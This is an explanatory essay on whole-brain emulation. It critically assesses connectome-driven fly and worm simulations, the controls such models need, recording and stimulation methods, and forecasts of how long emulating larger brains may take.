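In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that aims to emulate brains, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand towards slices of banana. The fly stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, then walks on and begins to eat. A cloud of dots in the shape of a fly's brain flickers beside it. The announcement called this the first closed loop from perception to action in a whole-brain emulation. BAAIWorm had closed such a loop in 2024, though with fewer than half of the worm's neurons.

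Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model connected to a simulated fly body. The brain is the 2024 model by Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues. The body is NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints and a shape taken from an X-ray scan. Every 15 milliseconds, the software activates sensory neurons according to what the body is touching, runs the brain model, reads the activity of a few chosen neurons, and sends commands to controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements.

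Eon's engineers used the neuron oDN1 to control the simulated fly's forward speed, DNa01 and DNa02 for steering, neurons that carry grooming commands out of the brain for grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 for feeding. They set by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. Sapkal and colleagues had found that silencing oDN1 had no clear effect on walking flies, so real flies must have other ways to set their speed. Eon also connected the motion-vision model of Lappalainen and colleagues, but describes its activity as somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does.

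The brain model therefore supplies commands such as "forward" or "left", and the controllers convert them into leg movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord do this, and Eon's model includes none of them. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the video would look much the same if a three-line script replaced the connectome: groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk forward. NeuroMechFly's developers had already shown similar behaviour without a connectome.

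A couple of days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026) quotes him as calling it "a real uploaded animal" in the company's view. Uploading usually means transferring a particular animal into a computer, a stronger claim than emulation. Andregg later argued that uploading comes in degrees. The essay objects that, by this definition, the 2024 brain model was already a partial upload before it had a body.

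Shiu was more cautious. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's technical post also claims much less than the announcement. According to the post, the fly has almost no learning or internal states, and the work does not prove that structure alone can reproduce a fly's full range of behaviour.

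The post names the components and the neurons, but it omits the hand-chosen mappings and reports no measurements of the fly's performance or comparison with a different network. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus told The Transmitter that a random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might also produce a walking fly. Without the specifics, he said, nobody could tell whether Eon's model was any more accurate than a random network. Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* called for the field to agree on definitions and measures of success. Eon says it is drafting a framework for specifying how faithful an emulation is.

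### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a University of Washington team showed that a realistic walk proves little about the nervous-system model controlling it. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of *C. elegans*, a legless worm, to a simulated fly, which then walked like a fly.

The worm network has 302 neurons with graded activity: 82 sensory neurons, 80 interneurons and 140 motor neurons. The researchers set each connection's strength from its number of synapses and its sign from the sending neuron's transmitter, and did not train any of these values. The simulated fly body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles change. The researchers mixed these signals at random and fed the mixtures to the worm's sensory neurons without regard to what each neuron detects in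 a worm, so a neuron that normally responds to smell could receive information about a fly's leg joint.

All the learning took place in a decoder between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs. The decoder compressed the motor neurons' activity into 16 numbers, then converted those into commands for 42 joint motors. The team used deep reinforcement learning to train it to imitate the recorded joint movements of walking flies. The trained model reproduced the movements of individual joints and the coordination between legs. The evidence in the March preprint is a video and example traces laid over those of real flies, with no overall error score. However, the argument only required the walking to be convincing.

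A simplified case shows why such an unsuitable network can succeed. Suppose a leg steps at a steady rhythm $\omega$ and its sensors drive two neurons with different delays, so that the activity of one follows $\sin\omega t$ and the activity of the other follows $\cos\omega t$. A decoder that adds them with weights $a$ and $b$ produces

$$a\sin\omega t + b\cos\omega t = R\sin(\omega t + \varphi), \qquad a = R\cos\varphi, \quad b = R\sin\varphi$$

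Training can adjust $a$ and $b$ to give the joint a rhythmic torque of any strength $R$ and timing $\varphi$. The network only has to pass on the rhythm with a few different delays, which many networks with no resemblance to a fly's brain can do. In the sphinx, the worm neurons' activity was highly rhythmic because the stepping legs were driving it.

Engineers use the same property deliberately in reservoir computing, where signals pass through a fixed pool of model neurons and training mostly adjusts the output. They normally connect the pool at random, according to ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024). Brunton and colleagues argue that a random network could replace their worm just as well, though the March preprint does not report trying one. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that, as a control, other groups should give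 their models random wiring and see whether they still produce the behaviour.

The sphinx shows that a body can move like a fly even if the network attached to it does not work like a fly's brain. It does not show that the fly's wiring is irrelevant to the fly's behaviour. The argument depends on a trained decoder, so it does not apply to the 2024 tests in which Shiu and colleagues predicted the effects of individual cell types without one. The sphinx also differs somewhat from Eon's design, in which engineers set the link from the brain to the controllers by hand. Eon's design arguably requires even less of the brain, since a constant "forward" signal should be enough to keep its controller walking.

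Brunton and colleagues are optimistic about embodied models whose connections to the body are biologically correct. To build one, researchers would have to match thousands of neurons to the sensors or muscles they serve, and so far they have matched only some.

### Flies playing video games

More demonstrations followed in September 2026, after the release of the male fly's map. Software engineer Alex Wormuth connected the map to the shooting game Doom. In a post that Gizmodo (2026) reproduced, Wormuth explained that each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons and that software converts the resulting activity into game controls. When the player takes damage, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons as reinforcement. Another programmer, Jessica Paquette, used the map to play Super Mario 64, and her video shows Mario jumping and repeatedly bumping into walls. HotHardware's *Google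 Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* also reports versions for the rhythm game Beat Saber and for Minecraft, where the network drove a virtual fly.

The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind these projects and concluded that most of those he could check did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the Beat Saber version acknowledged training it heavily on one song, and it did not work on others. The network made little use of what was on the screen, so it had probably learned a fixed sequence of moves. Other projects trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's own connection strengths until the network could play. Mineault thinks the connectome is irrelevant in such cases, for much the same reason as in the sphinx.

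Stimulating dopamine neurons makes a network learn only if the developer also supplies a rule for changing synapses, as Asis did for odours. Without such a rule, stimulating them after each injury adds activity without changing any synapses.

### Adding the nerve cord

Mineault still thinks the new map could transform simulation, because it includes the nerve cord. A modeller with a map of the brain alone has to choose a few of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body, and guess what each one controls. With the nerve cord, the modeller can trace signals to the motor neurons. Muñoz Arias's networks include just over 800 motor neurons for each of two flies, the male and the female whose brain and nerve cord Minnick and colleagues had simulated.

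Minnick and colleagues also put their network in NeuroMechFly's body, without training any part of the link. They tested 20 simulated flies, which differed only in random input and starting conditions, in nine arenas with 32 sources of odour. On average, the flies reached 30.25 sources. After the researchers rewired the network, keeping the number and signs of each neuron's connections, the flies reached 5.8. Removing the mushroom body, the part of the brain that learns about odours, cut the number to 3.45. A random walk at the same speed reached 2.2.

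These results seem to show that the fly's wiring can navigate by smell, but the link to the body included a hand-written rule for turning. It shortens the strides of the legs on the side with more odour, which turns the fly towards the smell. As Muñoz Arias reconstructs it, the rule multiplies stride size by

$$1 - 0.8\,|e|\,v$$

where $e$ is the difference in odour between the two sides, which the software calculates directly from the arena. The network supplies only $v$, the balance between output neurons that promote approach and those that promote avoidance. In the intact network $v$ was 1.41, so an odour difference of 0.5 shortened the strides by 56%. After rewiring, $v$ was 0.11 and the same difference shortened them by 4%.

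When Minnick and colleagues fixed $v$ at 1.44 in flies without a mushroom body, every fly reached all three sources in a test arena. They concluded that the removal and the rewiring had both disrupted the signal $v$, and that the experiment did not show that the connectome calculates the turn.

Muñoz Arias rebuilt the loop imperfectly, with flies reaching 22.8 sources instead of 30.25, but rewiring the flies and removing the mushroom body each caused large drops again. With the turning rule switched off, intact flies did no better than a random walk. With $v$ fixed at 1, intact flies reached 23.5 sources, rewired flies 22.9, and flies without a mushroom body 24.8. The original difference was therefore real, but it came from the value of $v$ rather than from a circuit that steers.

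The same limit applies to the learning that Minnick and colleagues demonstrated. They weakened synapses in the mushroom body while the fly was near an odour, until $v$ fell from 1.41 to −0.33. A negative $v$ reverses the turning rule, and none of the 20 trained flies then reached the source. In the unmodified network, the same training worked almost as well with no odour present, so the flies had not learned to link the odour with punishment. They learned that link only in the version with the repaired smell circuit, where far fewer odour-representing neurons fired without an odour.

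### What the wiring did without a trained controller

In other experiments, Muñoz Arias connected the motor neurons to simulated muscles using fixed rules instead of a trained controller. Sugar on the mouthparts made the proboscis extend in all five runs with each fly's map. When a simulated force pushed a leg joint, sensors in the leg activated motor neurons that resisted the push. This reflex occurred in 39 of 40 tests with different muscles or motors, including a geared electric motor, so it does not depend on the details of one muscle model.

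Neither network could make the simulated body stand or walk. The body stayed slumped at 0.75 to 0.86 millimetres above the ground, compared with 1.1 to 1.5 for a standing fly, and tipped over when its legs moved. The spiking leg circuits almost never produced a rhythm. A simpler model that gave each neuron a smoothly varying firing rate produced one in about five of the male's six leg circuits and three of the female's, but the legs did not coordinate. In free flight, the simulated fly tipped past 45 degrees within a quarter of a second. It stayed in the air only under a controller trained to fly, which the connectome model could steer.

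Muñoz Arias suggests that synapse counts may be poor estimates of synaptic strength, that the missing gap junctions and neuromodulators may be needed for coordination, or that the body model may be wrong. The last explanation is plausible for flight, because air and joint friction halved the simulated body's rotation in about half a wingbeat, whereas real flies take about two wingbeats. These experiments cannot distinguish between the three explanations, so adding the nerve cord removes only one of many guesses about the link to the body.

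### Controls for an embodied model

The first control, which Cowley suggested, is fair only if the modeller retrains any decoder for each random version, as with the motion networks, and checks what the randomisation changes. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found that two standard randomisation methods sent more than 10% of the output from smell neurons directly to neurons that control movement, compared with 0.012% in the real fly. Such shortcuts could help or harm a simulated animal for reasons unrelated to the rest of its wiring. In Park's experiment, where simulated animals evolved to find food, those with fly wiring ended slightly behind both random groups.

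Randomising the wiring in stages shows which features matter. In Muñoz Arias's networks, MN9 still responded to sugar when connections moved to different neurons of the same type, but barely responded when the synapse counts were shuffled. A handful of random networks is not enough for a firm conclusion, however. If the real wiring is no different from $n$ random versions, the chance that it will still score highest or lowest is

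$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

With the five random networks that Muñoz Arias used in most tests, that is one in three. Reducing it to 5% would take 39.

Another control is to remove the network and drive the body's controllers with a constant signal, a random signal or a short script. If the behaviour still occurs, it did not need the connectome. When the network supplies only one or two numbers, the modeller should also hold those numbers constant, as in the odour experiments.

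Replaying a model's recorded commands from a different starting position tests whether the model uses its senses. In an arena, Minnick and colleagues' simulated flies reached 94% of the sources with their senses connected and 2% on replay. Muñoz Arias also tested a walking fly without the hand-written odour rule. With the female's map, it reached 5.0 of the 32 sources, and it reached 4.4 when its commands were replayed, so most of its advantage over a random walk came from the shape of its path. Passing this test shows only that sensory input matters somewhere in the loop, because a hand-written rule can use that input without the connectome.

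Modellers should also vary the values they guessed and repeat the experiment with another animal's map. The resistance reflex passed most such checks, although it appeared only with the higher guess for the sensors' firing rate. Walking speed did not pass, because under a ready-made walking controller it ranged from 4.6 to 14 millimetres a second depending on the type of muscle or motor.

The strongest evidence would come from changing individual neurons and comparing the effects in the simulated body with those in living flies. Minnick and colleagues made some of these comparisons with all their turning rules switched off. Activating DNa01 on either side turned the simulated fly towards that side, as in real flies, but the rewired network did not reproduce this pattern. Activating DNp09, which can make real flies walk forward or freeze, slowed the simulated fly. These comparisons used already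 published experiments, so a harder test would be to record the model's predictions before anyone activates or silences the neurons in a living fly.

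## The measurements that would fill the gaps

Experimenters could in principle measure many of the values that modellers now guess, but only in living animals. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while resolving single spikes. Even a complete recording would not show which neurons drive which, so some researchers also want to stimulate every neuron of the worm. Neither approach looks practical for a mouse or human brain, so modellers there may have to infer what each neuron does from its structure and molecules.

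### What researchers have recorded so far

*Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans* (Atanas, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports some of the best worm recordings. A motorised microscope stage kept each worm's head in view as it crawled. *ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) reports a recording of most of the brain of a single six-day-old zebrafish larva.

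| | Worm | Larval zebrafish | What a full model would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded | About 143 of 302 | 71,721 of roughly 100,000 | At least 90% |
| Images per second | 1.7 | 1.1 | 10 to 100 in the worm, 100 or more in the fish |
| Time per animal | 16 minutes | 2 hours | Long enough to include learning |
| Movement | Free | Paralysed | Free |
| Neurons stimulated | None | None | Every neuron, alone and in combination |

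The target recording speed for the worm comes from Haspel and colleagues. Recordings of the fish need to be at least as fast because its neurons spike, and the fastest ones spike about 100 times in the time the microscope took to scan the brain once.

The worms could move freely, but they did not lay eggs or defecate under the microscope, so the data do not show how the nervous system controls either behaviour. Confining the fluorescent protein to the cell nucleus made neurons easier to tell apart but hid signals that stay within one part of a fibre. Longer recordings are possible, but Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a worm can tolerate only a few hours of imaging over its two-week life, in sessions of 5 to 15 minutes.

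Lueckmann and colleagues paralysed the fish with a toxin. Electrodes on its tail picked up signals from the motor nerves, and a computer used them to move stripes projected beneath the fish, as if it were swimming. A sheet of laser light swept through the transparent brain while a camera photographed 72 slices. Each scan captured about 196 million points. Ten scans a second would produce nearly two billion, so faster scanning would require coarser images or covering less of the brain. The risk of light damage limited the session to about two hours, and some cells on the underside of the brain were too deep to image.

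Proteins that respond directly to voltage are faster than calcium indicators. Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of individual neurons in several hundred worms at 20 to 250 images a second, but each recording lasted a minute at most. In larval zebrafish, voltage recordings are approaching tens of thousands of neurons at speeds that could reveal spikes. Methods for measuring chemical signals are much less advanced. Sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators, so a researcher who recorded every voltage in the worm would still not see most peptides being released.

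### One fish with both activity and wiring

Lueckmann and colleagues published the fish recording as a test for forecasting programs. Each program receives either 4 or 256 images and predicts the next 32, which cover about half a minute. Most programs did better than simple guesses, such as each neuron's recent average. But with only four images, 67 of 120 runs predicted the last of the 32 images no better than another simple method, which replays each neuron's average response to whatever the fish was seeing. Nobody knows how much better a perfect program could do, because some brain activity is random.

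With the longer history, a program that predicted each neuron only from its own past did about as well as programs that could use the rest of the brain. A model can therefore forecast activity fairly well without representing any influence of one neuron on another. Such a model could not predict the effect of silencing a neuron.

After the recording, the researchers imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. By March 2025 software had traced the cells and specialists were correcting its mistakes. The images contain about 190,000 cell bodies, including cells that are not neurons, and a preliminary alignment had matched about 45,000 of them to the recording. When the work is finished, the fish will be the first vertebrate to have both its activity and its wiring mapped across the whole brain.

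With wiring and activity from the same fish, modellers would not have to combine one animal's wiring with another's activity, as nearly every model in the earlier sections does. They could also identify the fish's sensory neurons and treat them as inputs. But the data come from only one fish, and Lueckmann and colleagues expect models trained on it to do worse on others. Nobody stimulated its neurons, and electron microscopy shows little about their molecules.

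### Why recording alone cannot settle cause

Suppose neurons A and B both send signals to neuron C, whose activity is

$$x_C = w_A x_A + w_B x_B + \text{noise}$$

If A and B always rise and fall together, a recording reveals the sum $w_A + w_B$ but not how much each contributes. In practice they will be correlated less than perfectly. If they vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, estimating the difference between the two strengths as precisely as their sum takes

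$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times as much data. For a correlation of 0.98, that is 99 times as much. Now suppose experimenters stimulate A and B independently and at random, adding as much variation as the neurons show naturally. The correlation falls to 0.49 and the factor to about 3.

If an unrecorded neuron drives both A and C, more recording would not help, but stimulating A would, because the experimenter then chooses when A becomes active.

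The same ambiguity applies to behaviour. Atanas and colleagues found that the activity of about 59% of the recorded neurons was related to the worm's movement or feeding. They point out that such a neuron may help cause the behaviour or may receive signals about it. They could use the neurons' current activity to estimate how fast a worm had been moving up to 20 seconds earlier, but not how fast it would move next. A model fitted to such data could easily represent a neuron that receives signals about movement as one that causes it.

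Haspel and colleagues found that, in simulated networks of 100 neurons, longer recordings improved their predictions somewhat and artificial stimulation improved them much more. Real neurons will probably be harder to work out, because the simulated ones followed a simple rule.

### A plan to stimulate every neuron in the worm

The signal atlas of Randi and colleagues gives the average effect of one stimulated neuron on another for most pairs in the head. Haspel and colleagues want to go further and measure each neuron's input-output function across the whole body, including how its inputs combine. Their plan uses mostly existing tools:

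- A system of tiny fluid channels would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a fast light-sheet microscope, which would scan all of them about ten times a second.
- Each neuron would have a 1 in 150 chance of making a light-activated protein, so a typical worm would have about two such neurons. A flash over the whole animal would activate only those, without the need for an aimed laser.
- Coloured markers would identify every neuron, so that researchers could combine data from different worms.

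They estimate the total recording time as

$$T = c^2 K \Delta t$$

where $K$ is the number of unknown values in one neuron's function, $\Delta t$ is the 10 seconds needed to estimate one value, and $c = 3$ is a cautious allowance for correlated inputs. $K$ might be only 30 if neurons simply add up their inputs, or 100,000 if many groups of three inputs interact. Haspel and colleagues chose 10,000, while stressing that nobody knows the right number. This gives 900,000 seconds, or 250 hours (the paper mistakenly prints 250 days), which they could collect by recording 900 worms for 1,000 seconds each. With $K$ at 30 the answer would be 45 minutes, and with $K$ at 100,000 it would be 2,500 hours.

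The 250-hour estimate is probably too low for testing combinations of neurons. Among 900 worms, each neuron would be light-sensitive in about six. Any particular pair would be light-sensitive together in only one worm in 22,500, so about 96% of pairs would not be light-sensitive together in any of the 900. Haspel and colleagues think one microscope could process 50,000 worms a year, which would provide most pairs at least once. The estimate also counts ten seconds of imaging, at ten images a second, as about 100 observations, but calcium signals fade so slowly that successive images largely repeat one another.

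If the plan works, the model should crawl, feed, defecate and lay eggs like a worm, and respond correctly when someone stimulates or silences a neuron. It would not learn, because Haspel and colleagues leave out behaviours that take longer than a recording of several minutes. The model could therefore pass the first three tests of a working simulation but not the fourth.

### Doubts about the plan

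Paralysed worms are convenient to image, but they get no feedback from their own movement, and their neurons may behave differently in other states. Atanas and colleagues found that in about 30% of neurons, the relationship between activity and behaviour changed with the worm's state. An input-output function measured in one state may therefore be wrong in another. The crab's stomach circuit similarly changes with its chemical surroundings. Haspel and colleagues plan to make their functions depend on the animal's state, and suggest testing the finished model on recordings from freely moving worms. Covering more states will require more recording, however.

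Pooling data from thousands of animals is another risk. Zanichelli and colleagues cite evidence that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex, and say it is unclear how much this matters for simulation. Haspel and colleagues would measure the variation and build perhaps 1,000 slightly different virtual worms, whose behaviour should vary as much as real worms' behaviour does. Building them requires knowing which values vary together, because values that compensate for each other cannot be drawn independently. With about two light-sensitive neurons per worm, no single animal would reveal many of these combinations.

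Funding and organisation are also uncertain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the group had not made any funding proposal public by September 2025. A month later, two of its members were still arguing that the work should start.

### Mapping molecules in the same worms

*Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (Boyden and Körding, 2025) proposes keeping the stimulation experiments and adding a second stage. After recording a worm's responses, researchers would preserve the animal and map its wiring and molecules. They would repeat this in many worms, collecting activity, wiring and molecular data from each one.

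The main tool for the second stage is expansion microscopy. Researchers embed preserved tissue in a gel that swells, pulling the tissue's molecules apart. Asterisk gives the limit of an ordinary light microscope as 200 to 250 nanometres, so after a tenfold expansion the same microscope can resolve details that were originally 20 to 25 nanometres apart. That is fine enough to follow most nerve fibres. Unlike standard electron microscopy, the method can also show where particular proteins are, including the receptors and ion channels that modellers now have to guess.

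Boyden and Körding describe two kinds of model that could use these data. One would treat each neuron as a unit with a measured input-output function. The other would calculate each neuron's electrical behaviour from the positions and speeds of its ion channels. To test either model, researchers could remove an ion channel or stimulate a neuron in the simulation, then do the same in a living worm.

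The molecular model is much more speculative. A map of proteins would show where a channel is, but the neuron equation also requires the current that the channel passes at each voltage. Boyden and Körding suggest predicting this with software similar to AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein structures, or measuring it by controlling proteins with light. Either would be a large project. The staining is also at an early stage. Their article shows a worm expanded threefold with labels for three proteins, whereas the worm's genes encode about 150 receptors for peptides alone. Other researchers have expanded worms up to twentyfold, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that the animal's tough skin often keeps labels out.

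A reader's comment on the article asked why this plan should succeed where OpenWorm had not. The best answer is that it would collect the missing data before anyone built the model, but it would still need the steady funding and staff that OpenWorm lacked.

### Why larger brains may need another method

Current microscopes can image living brain tissue to a depth of about 750 micrometres, according to Asterisk. A larval zebrafish's brain is about 250 micrometres deep, but a mouse's is several millimetres. The largest mouse recordings cover about a million neurons near the surface, or roughly 1% of the brain. In humans, researchers can record single neurons only in patients undergoing treatment, and only in tiny regions.

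The number of inputs is just as serious a problem. A neuron in the human cortex receives around 10,000 inputs, which form about 50 million pairs. If every pair could interact, Haspel and colleagues' formula gives a continuous recording time of about 140 years, even if researchers could reach the neuron and stimulate all its inputs. Haspel and colleagues agree that the approach seems infeasible for human cortical neurons.

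Researchers can take as long as they like to slice, expand and image preserved tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues report that expansion has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex while preserving protein labels, and that faster, coarser methods have already imaged entire mouse brains. They therefore expect structural maps of mammalian brains to become feasible long before complete recordings do.

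### Inferring function from structure

To use such maps, modellers would need a rule that converts a neuron's structure into its behaviour:

$$\theta_n \approx f(m_n)$$

A rule $f$ would predict $\theta_n$, the values a simulation needs for neuron $n$, from $m_n$, a description of the neuron's shape, connections and molecules. Researchers would learn $f$ in small animals, where they can measure both $m_n$ and $\theta_n$, then apply it to large brains, where they can measure only $m_n$. Haspel and colleagues compare the worm data to a Rosetta Stone for this purpose.

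Gene activity is the most readily available molecular information. Biologists have profiles of which genes are active in each type of worm neuron, and OpenWorm plans to use such data to estimate ion channels. But gene activity shows which channels a cell is probably making, not how many reach the membrane or where they end up. Protein labels could show this for each cell, but not for every molecule at once.

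With 118 classes of neuron and about 150 peptide receptors, the worm may offer too few examples to learn a reliable rule. A rule that gave each receptor its own weight could fit almost any set of measurements from the 118 classes exactly, so the only meaningful test is to predict measurements from neurons left out of the fitting. The larval zebrafish has far more neurons, which would help, but researchers would also need to stimulate them and map their molecules.

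Fly modellers already use a simple rule of this kind to predict which neurons excite and which inhibit, though it misclassifies some, such as the neuron APL. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the general problem of inferring function from structure as unsolved, but they also mention a simulation of part of the larval zebrafish's eye-movement system that accurately predicted activity from the wiring. This is encouraging, although a specialised circuit whose job is already known is an easier case than a whole brain.

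The rule may not have to be exact. In the digit-recognition networks of Lappalainen and colleagues, a rough estimate of each connection's strength was enough for the copies to match the originals' activity closely. If protein labels could give similarly good estimates for real synapses, training or limited recordings might supply much of the rest. The labels would probably also have to distinguish cell types finely, since three broad groups were not enough in the same researchers' motion networks.

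A rule learned from worms might also fail in mice, even if it worked perfectly in worms. Mammalian neurons spike, unlike most worm neurons, and the receiving side of a worm synapse has about half as many kinds of protein as that of a mammalian synapse. Haspel and colleagues suggest checking the rule in organoids, small pieces of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory, where researchers could stimulate cells and measure the effects directly. Organoids lack the organisation of a whole brain, so they could test the rule for single neurons and local connections but not for a complete simulation. An earlier and cheaper check would be to fit the rule in one small animal and see whether it predicts measurements in another, such as a fly or a larval zebrafish.

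## What the record implies for the time emulation would take

The worm's record has led some people to expect that mapping a larger brain would be only the start of a much longer wait. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986.
- With 302 neurons, the worm should be the easiest animal to emulate.
- No working emulation of the worm exists.
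- A larger brain will therefore take at least as long after biologists map it, and probably much longer.

The 2011 essay *Whole Brain Emulation* concluded from the worm's record that human emulation was probably hundreds of years away. Its author explained the arithmetic in the discussion that followed. The worm had taken 25 years so far and might take ten more. It seemed to need about a hundredth as much discovery as a human brain, and early successes might attract enough people to speed up the work tenfold:

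$$\frac{100 \times (25 + 10)}{10} = 350 \text{ years}$$

The author gave this figure very wide error bars. It depends heavily on the guess of a hundredth, since a guess of a tenth would give 35 years. The author chose a small fraction because worms are thin and transparent, have few inputs and outputs, and learn little, so methods that work on them may fail in people. One reader replied that most of the work in the Human Genome Project had gone into developing methods, so its slow early pace was a poor guide to its later pace.

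Another reader thought the main difficulty was understanding individual cells, a problem that depends little on how many there are. If so, a correct worm emulation would appear only shortly before emulations of larger brains. The evidence partly supports this. Unknown ion channels, synaptic strengths and learning rules are a problem in every animal, and methods for finding them in one animal may help with others. But recording and stimulating every neuron becomes much harder as brains get larger.

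### Whether the worm had a fair trial

For most of the 40 years, nobody could have collected the data a worm model needs. The main tools arrived only in 2005 (light control of worm neurons), about 2013 (whole-brain imaging) and 2023 (the signal atlas). Dalrymple wrote in 2011 that it was only just becoming reasonable to propose a machine that could read and stimulate neurons anywhere in a living worm. The 1986 map was also incomplete, as the large revisions of 2011 and 2019 showed.

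Few people were working on brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a summary of the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues, everyone focused specifically on it would fit in one workshop room. The summary puts global funding for basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past two decades. That figure may be several times too low, depending on what counts as basic neuroscience, but either way only a small part of the money went to emulation.

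So the long delay is weaker evidence of difficulty than it first appears. It still matters for forecasting dates, because the neglect could continue. If funders were not interested enough to pay for emulating a worm, they may not pay for emulating a mouse, which would cost far more.

The worm is also hard to record. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and its body twists into loops that no current software can follow. Researchers have recorded a larger share of a larval zebrafish's brain than of the worm's nervous system, although the fish has about 300 times as many neurons. Most fly neurons spike, which probably also makes them easier to model than the worm's.

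In other ways the worm is the easy case. Stephen Larson of OpenWorm argued this in 2011, replying to a neuroscientist interested in starting with a well-studied part of a mammal's brain. He pointed out that every worm neuron has a name, while biologists still disagreed about the cell types in the retina. He added that calcium imaging was far easier in worms, and that researchers could alter a worm's genes immediately by feeding it, while a mutant mouse took months. The animal that is easiest to map and manipulate may therefore not be the easiest to record or simulate.

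No working worm emulation exists, but modellers have had partial success with the fly. In 2023, about a year before the FlyWire map was formally published, Shiu and colleagues released a fly model that predicts some feeding and grooming responses. This is good evidence that a map can be useful to modellers without decades of delay. It is much weaker evidence about a complete emulation, and the fly's map is too recent to show how long the rest will take.

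### How much the starting date matters

A simple calculation shows the effect of counting from 1986 or from a later date. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance $p$ of producing a working worm emulation, and that before any attempts every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After $n$ years without success, small values of $p$ become more likely. The chance of success within the next $m$ years is then

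$$P = 1 - \int_0^1 (n+1)(1-p)^{n}(1-p)^{m}\,dp = 1 - \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of succession. With $n = 0$, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, which is hard to defend here. A more cautious version starts with a 10% chance, which replaces both 1s in the final fraction with 9s.

| Starting point | Years without success by 2026 | Chance of success by 2036 | Chance with the cautious version |
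|---|---|---|---|
| First wiring diagram, 1986 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| Whole-brain imaging, 2013 | 13 | 42% | 31% |
| Signal atlas, 2023 | 3 | 71% | 45% |

The 71% figure comes mostly from the opening assumption, because three years of failure provide little evidence. Counting from 1986 gives similar answers in both versions because 40 years of data outweigh the assumption.

These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, because the rule ignores partial progress and everything biologists know about the remaining obstacles. It also treats all years alike, although hardly anyone worked on the problem in many of them. If the effort per year tripled, the next ten years might count as 30, and the chance counting from 2013 would rise from 42% to 68%. The calculation applies only to the worm and does not show how long a larger brain would take.

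### Four stages and their order

A programme to emulate an animal has to map its wiring, collect functional data from living animals, fit a model and test it. Different teams can do the mapping and the recording at the same time, but the final fit needs both. In the simplest case, the total time is

$$T = \max(T_{map},\,T_{data}) + T_{fit} + T_{test}$$

Suppose mapping and functional data collection start together and take 10 and 15 years, and fitting and testing then take three more. The emulation is finished after 18 years, eight years after the map. If a faster microscope cuts the mapping to two years, the emulation still takes 18 years, but the wait after the map grows to 16. A long wait after a map can therefore mean that the mapping was unusually fast. This is partly what happened with the worm, whose map came 27 years before whole-brain imaging.

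If the wiring and the activity have to come from the same animal, researchers must instead record first, because mapping destroys the brain. Recording the zebrafish used by Lueckmann and colleagues took only two hours, but Schons reports that the project began in 2019, needed hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million. Correcting the wiring diagram was the most laborious part, and the team expected to finish it in 2026. Repeating the work on more fish should cost much less now that the methods exist.

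Some testing can also overlap with earlier stages. Experimenters can stimulate extra neurons while they collect the main data and withhold the results from the people fitting the model. But if the model fails because of a missing measurement, such as the effect of a peptide, the team has to return to the laboratory. The number of these rounds could affect the total time more than the length of any one stage, and the simple formula omits that number.

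### Forecasts and budgets

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom thought human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if models of neurons' electrical behaviour were detailed enough. Nobody yet knows whether they are. Sandberg has also given 2064 as the median year for the technology's arrival, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

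Dalrymple gave much more precise forecasts in 2011. He put the chance of a complete functional simulation of the worm's nervous system at 76% by June 2014 and 99.8% by the start of 2020. Both dates passed without one. He had allowed only a 0.16% chance that the problem would prove too hard to solve in eight years. Other readers warned him about the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. He agreed that he was probably committing it, but said that knowing about it did not make it go away. Another reader correctly predicted, with 90% confidence, that there would be no worm emulation by 2015.

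According to the 2025 summary, emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as flies and small fish, should be possible "within the decade" and would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons estimates that it would take three to eight years, or until about 2029 to 2034, and cost around $100 million. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, published the same range in May 2026, but one of its researchers co-wrote the report, so this is not independent support. Shiu and Schons, who also co-wrote the report, have some incentive to be optimistic, because Shiu owns shares in Eon Systems and Schons's company coordinated the project.

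Schons suggests that a mouse emulation might cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that a human one might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive in the late 2040s. He says the costs could easily be ten times as high, and the work could take ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for humans. The human date could therefore slip to almost 2100. These estimates all depend on first succeeding with a smaller animal.

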